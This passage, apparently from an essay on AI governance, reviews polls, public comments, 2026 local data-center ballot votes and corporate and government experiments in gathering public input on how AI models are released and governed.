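Pollsters have asked much less about open models. In a September 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 47 percent opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23 percent supported it, according to the institute's announcement, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*.

*Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) gives the full question, which YouGov put to 1,128 people online. The question included supporters' claim that open-sourcing "democratizes AI" and keeps its power from being concentrated, and opponents' claim that bad actors could use open models to build biological weapons or spread propaganda. Respondents opposed open release by two to one, even though they had read the main argument from access.

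But 30 percent said they didn't know, even after reading a definition. The definition was also misleading, because it described open-source models as ones where "the code that created the model is public" and left out weights. The poll is good evidence that people were uneasy about spreading powerful models in 2023, but weak evidence about any particular rule for open weights today.

When the US Commerce Department's NTIA consulted the public on open weights in 2024, it asked 52 questions and received 326 distinct comments. Aaronson found that most commenters seemed to support open-source AI, though they worried about its risks. About three quarters of the comments came from individuals, but most people who gave their names had a direct stake in the subject, and very few consumers took part.

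The NTIA did not answer or describe the comments in its July 2024 report. An agency that relies on such comments could easily mistake developers' views for the public's. A poll avoids that mistake but includes many people who have never thought about the question.

### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, local voters in 10 states decided 41 measures on data centers, where companies train and run AI. Political Wire, citing CNBC's count in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), reported that voters sided against data centers almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

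These votes gave residents a more direct say than any poll does. But they measured consent to building AI infrastructure, and are only weak evidence of what residents think about access to AI. Someone can vote against a data center and use ChatGPT the same evening, because a data center in another state can handle the request. If enough towns refused, computing power could become scarcer and AI more expensive, but the residents were not voting on that. The results also don't represent the whole country, since campaigners probably pushed for votes where opposition was already strong.

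Polls on data centers show how much the details matter:

- In the September Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent said they would oppose a data center in their community, up from 65 percent in March.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center offered a neutral answer to 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026. It found 49 percent opposed, 21 percent in favor and 30 percent neutral.
- RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a local data center and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if monthly energy bills would rise by $5, and to 12 percent if they would rise by $50.
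- In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 percent preferred banning local data centers to allowing them with no AI-specific rules. Only 38 percent preferred a ban when the alternative included safeguards on AI.

The last result suggests that some people oppose data centers because they want more control over AI in general, and a local vote is one of their few chances to exercise any.

### Experiments in public input

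In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. In this project, called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles its own researchers had written. Aaronson quotes the finding that the public's model was "less biased across the board" and just as capable at core tasks. The project remained an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

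OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting democratic input. Their work led to prototypes and a small team inside the company. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave and changed some passages of its Model Spec in response, but the company chose which suggestions to accept.

Meta ran a larger early experiment with Stanford University in December 2022, bringing together nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries for a weekend of discussion. They considered 56 proposals on bullying and harassment on Meta's platforms. A similar group answered the same questionnaires without deliberating, so researchers could see how the discussion changed people's views. Meta decided separately whether to publish its Llama models.

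All three companies asked people how a product should behave or what rules it should follow. None let them decide whether to release a model, which is the main issue in disputes over access.

Citizens' assemblies are meant to be as representative as a good poll while giving participants time to learn about the subject. Organizers choose participants by lottery, let them question experts, and then ask the participants for recommendations. In 2023 Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran a national online assembly on AI with 40 paid participants, but no government had promised to act on the result. A group that small can also misrepresent public opinion by chance. If the country were evenly divided on a question, 40 randomly chosen people would split 24 to 16 or more unevenly about 27 percent of the time.

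In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 people joined an online assembly on fraud and other false content made with AI. Many of them wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. A law passed that year required this, though the government already had strong reasons to act against scams.

An assembly would find it harder to decide whether to release a frontier model, because the company may have to keep dangerous test results secret and an open rival may be only months behind. Recruiting and informing the assembly could take up much of that time. An assembly could more easily set standards in advance, such as how much added risk of a cyberattack the public would accept in return for wider access. Experts could then test each model against those standards without deciding for everyone else how much risk is acceptable.
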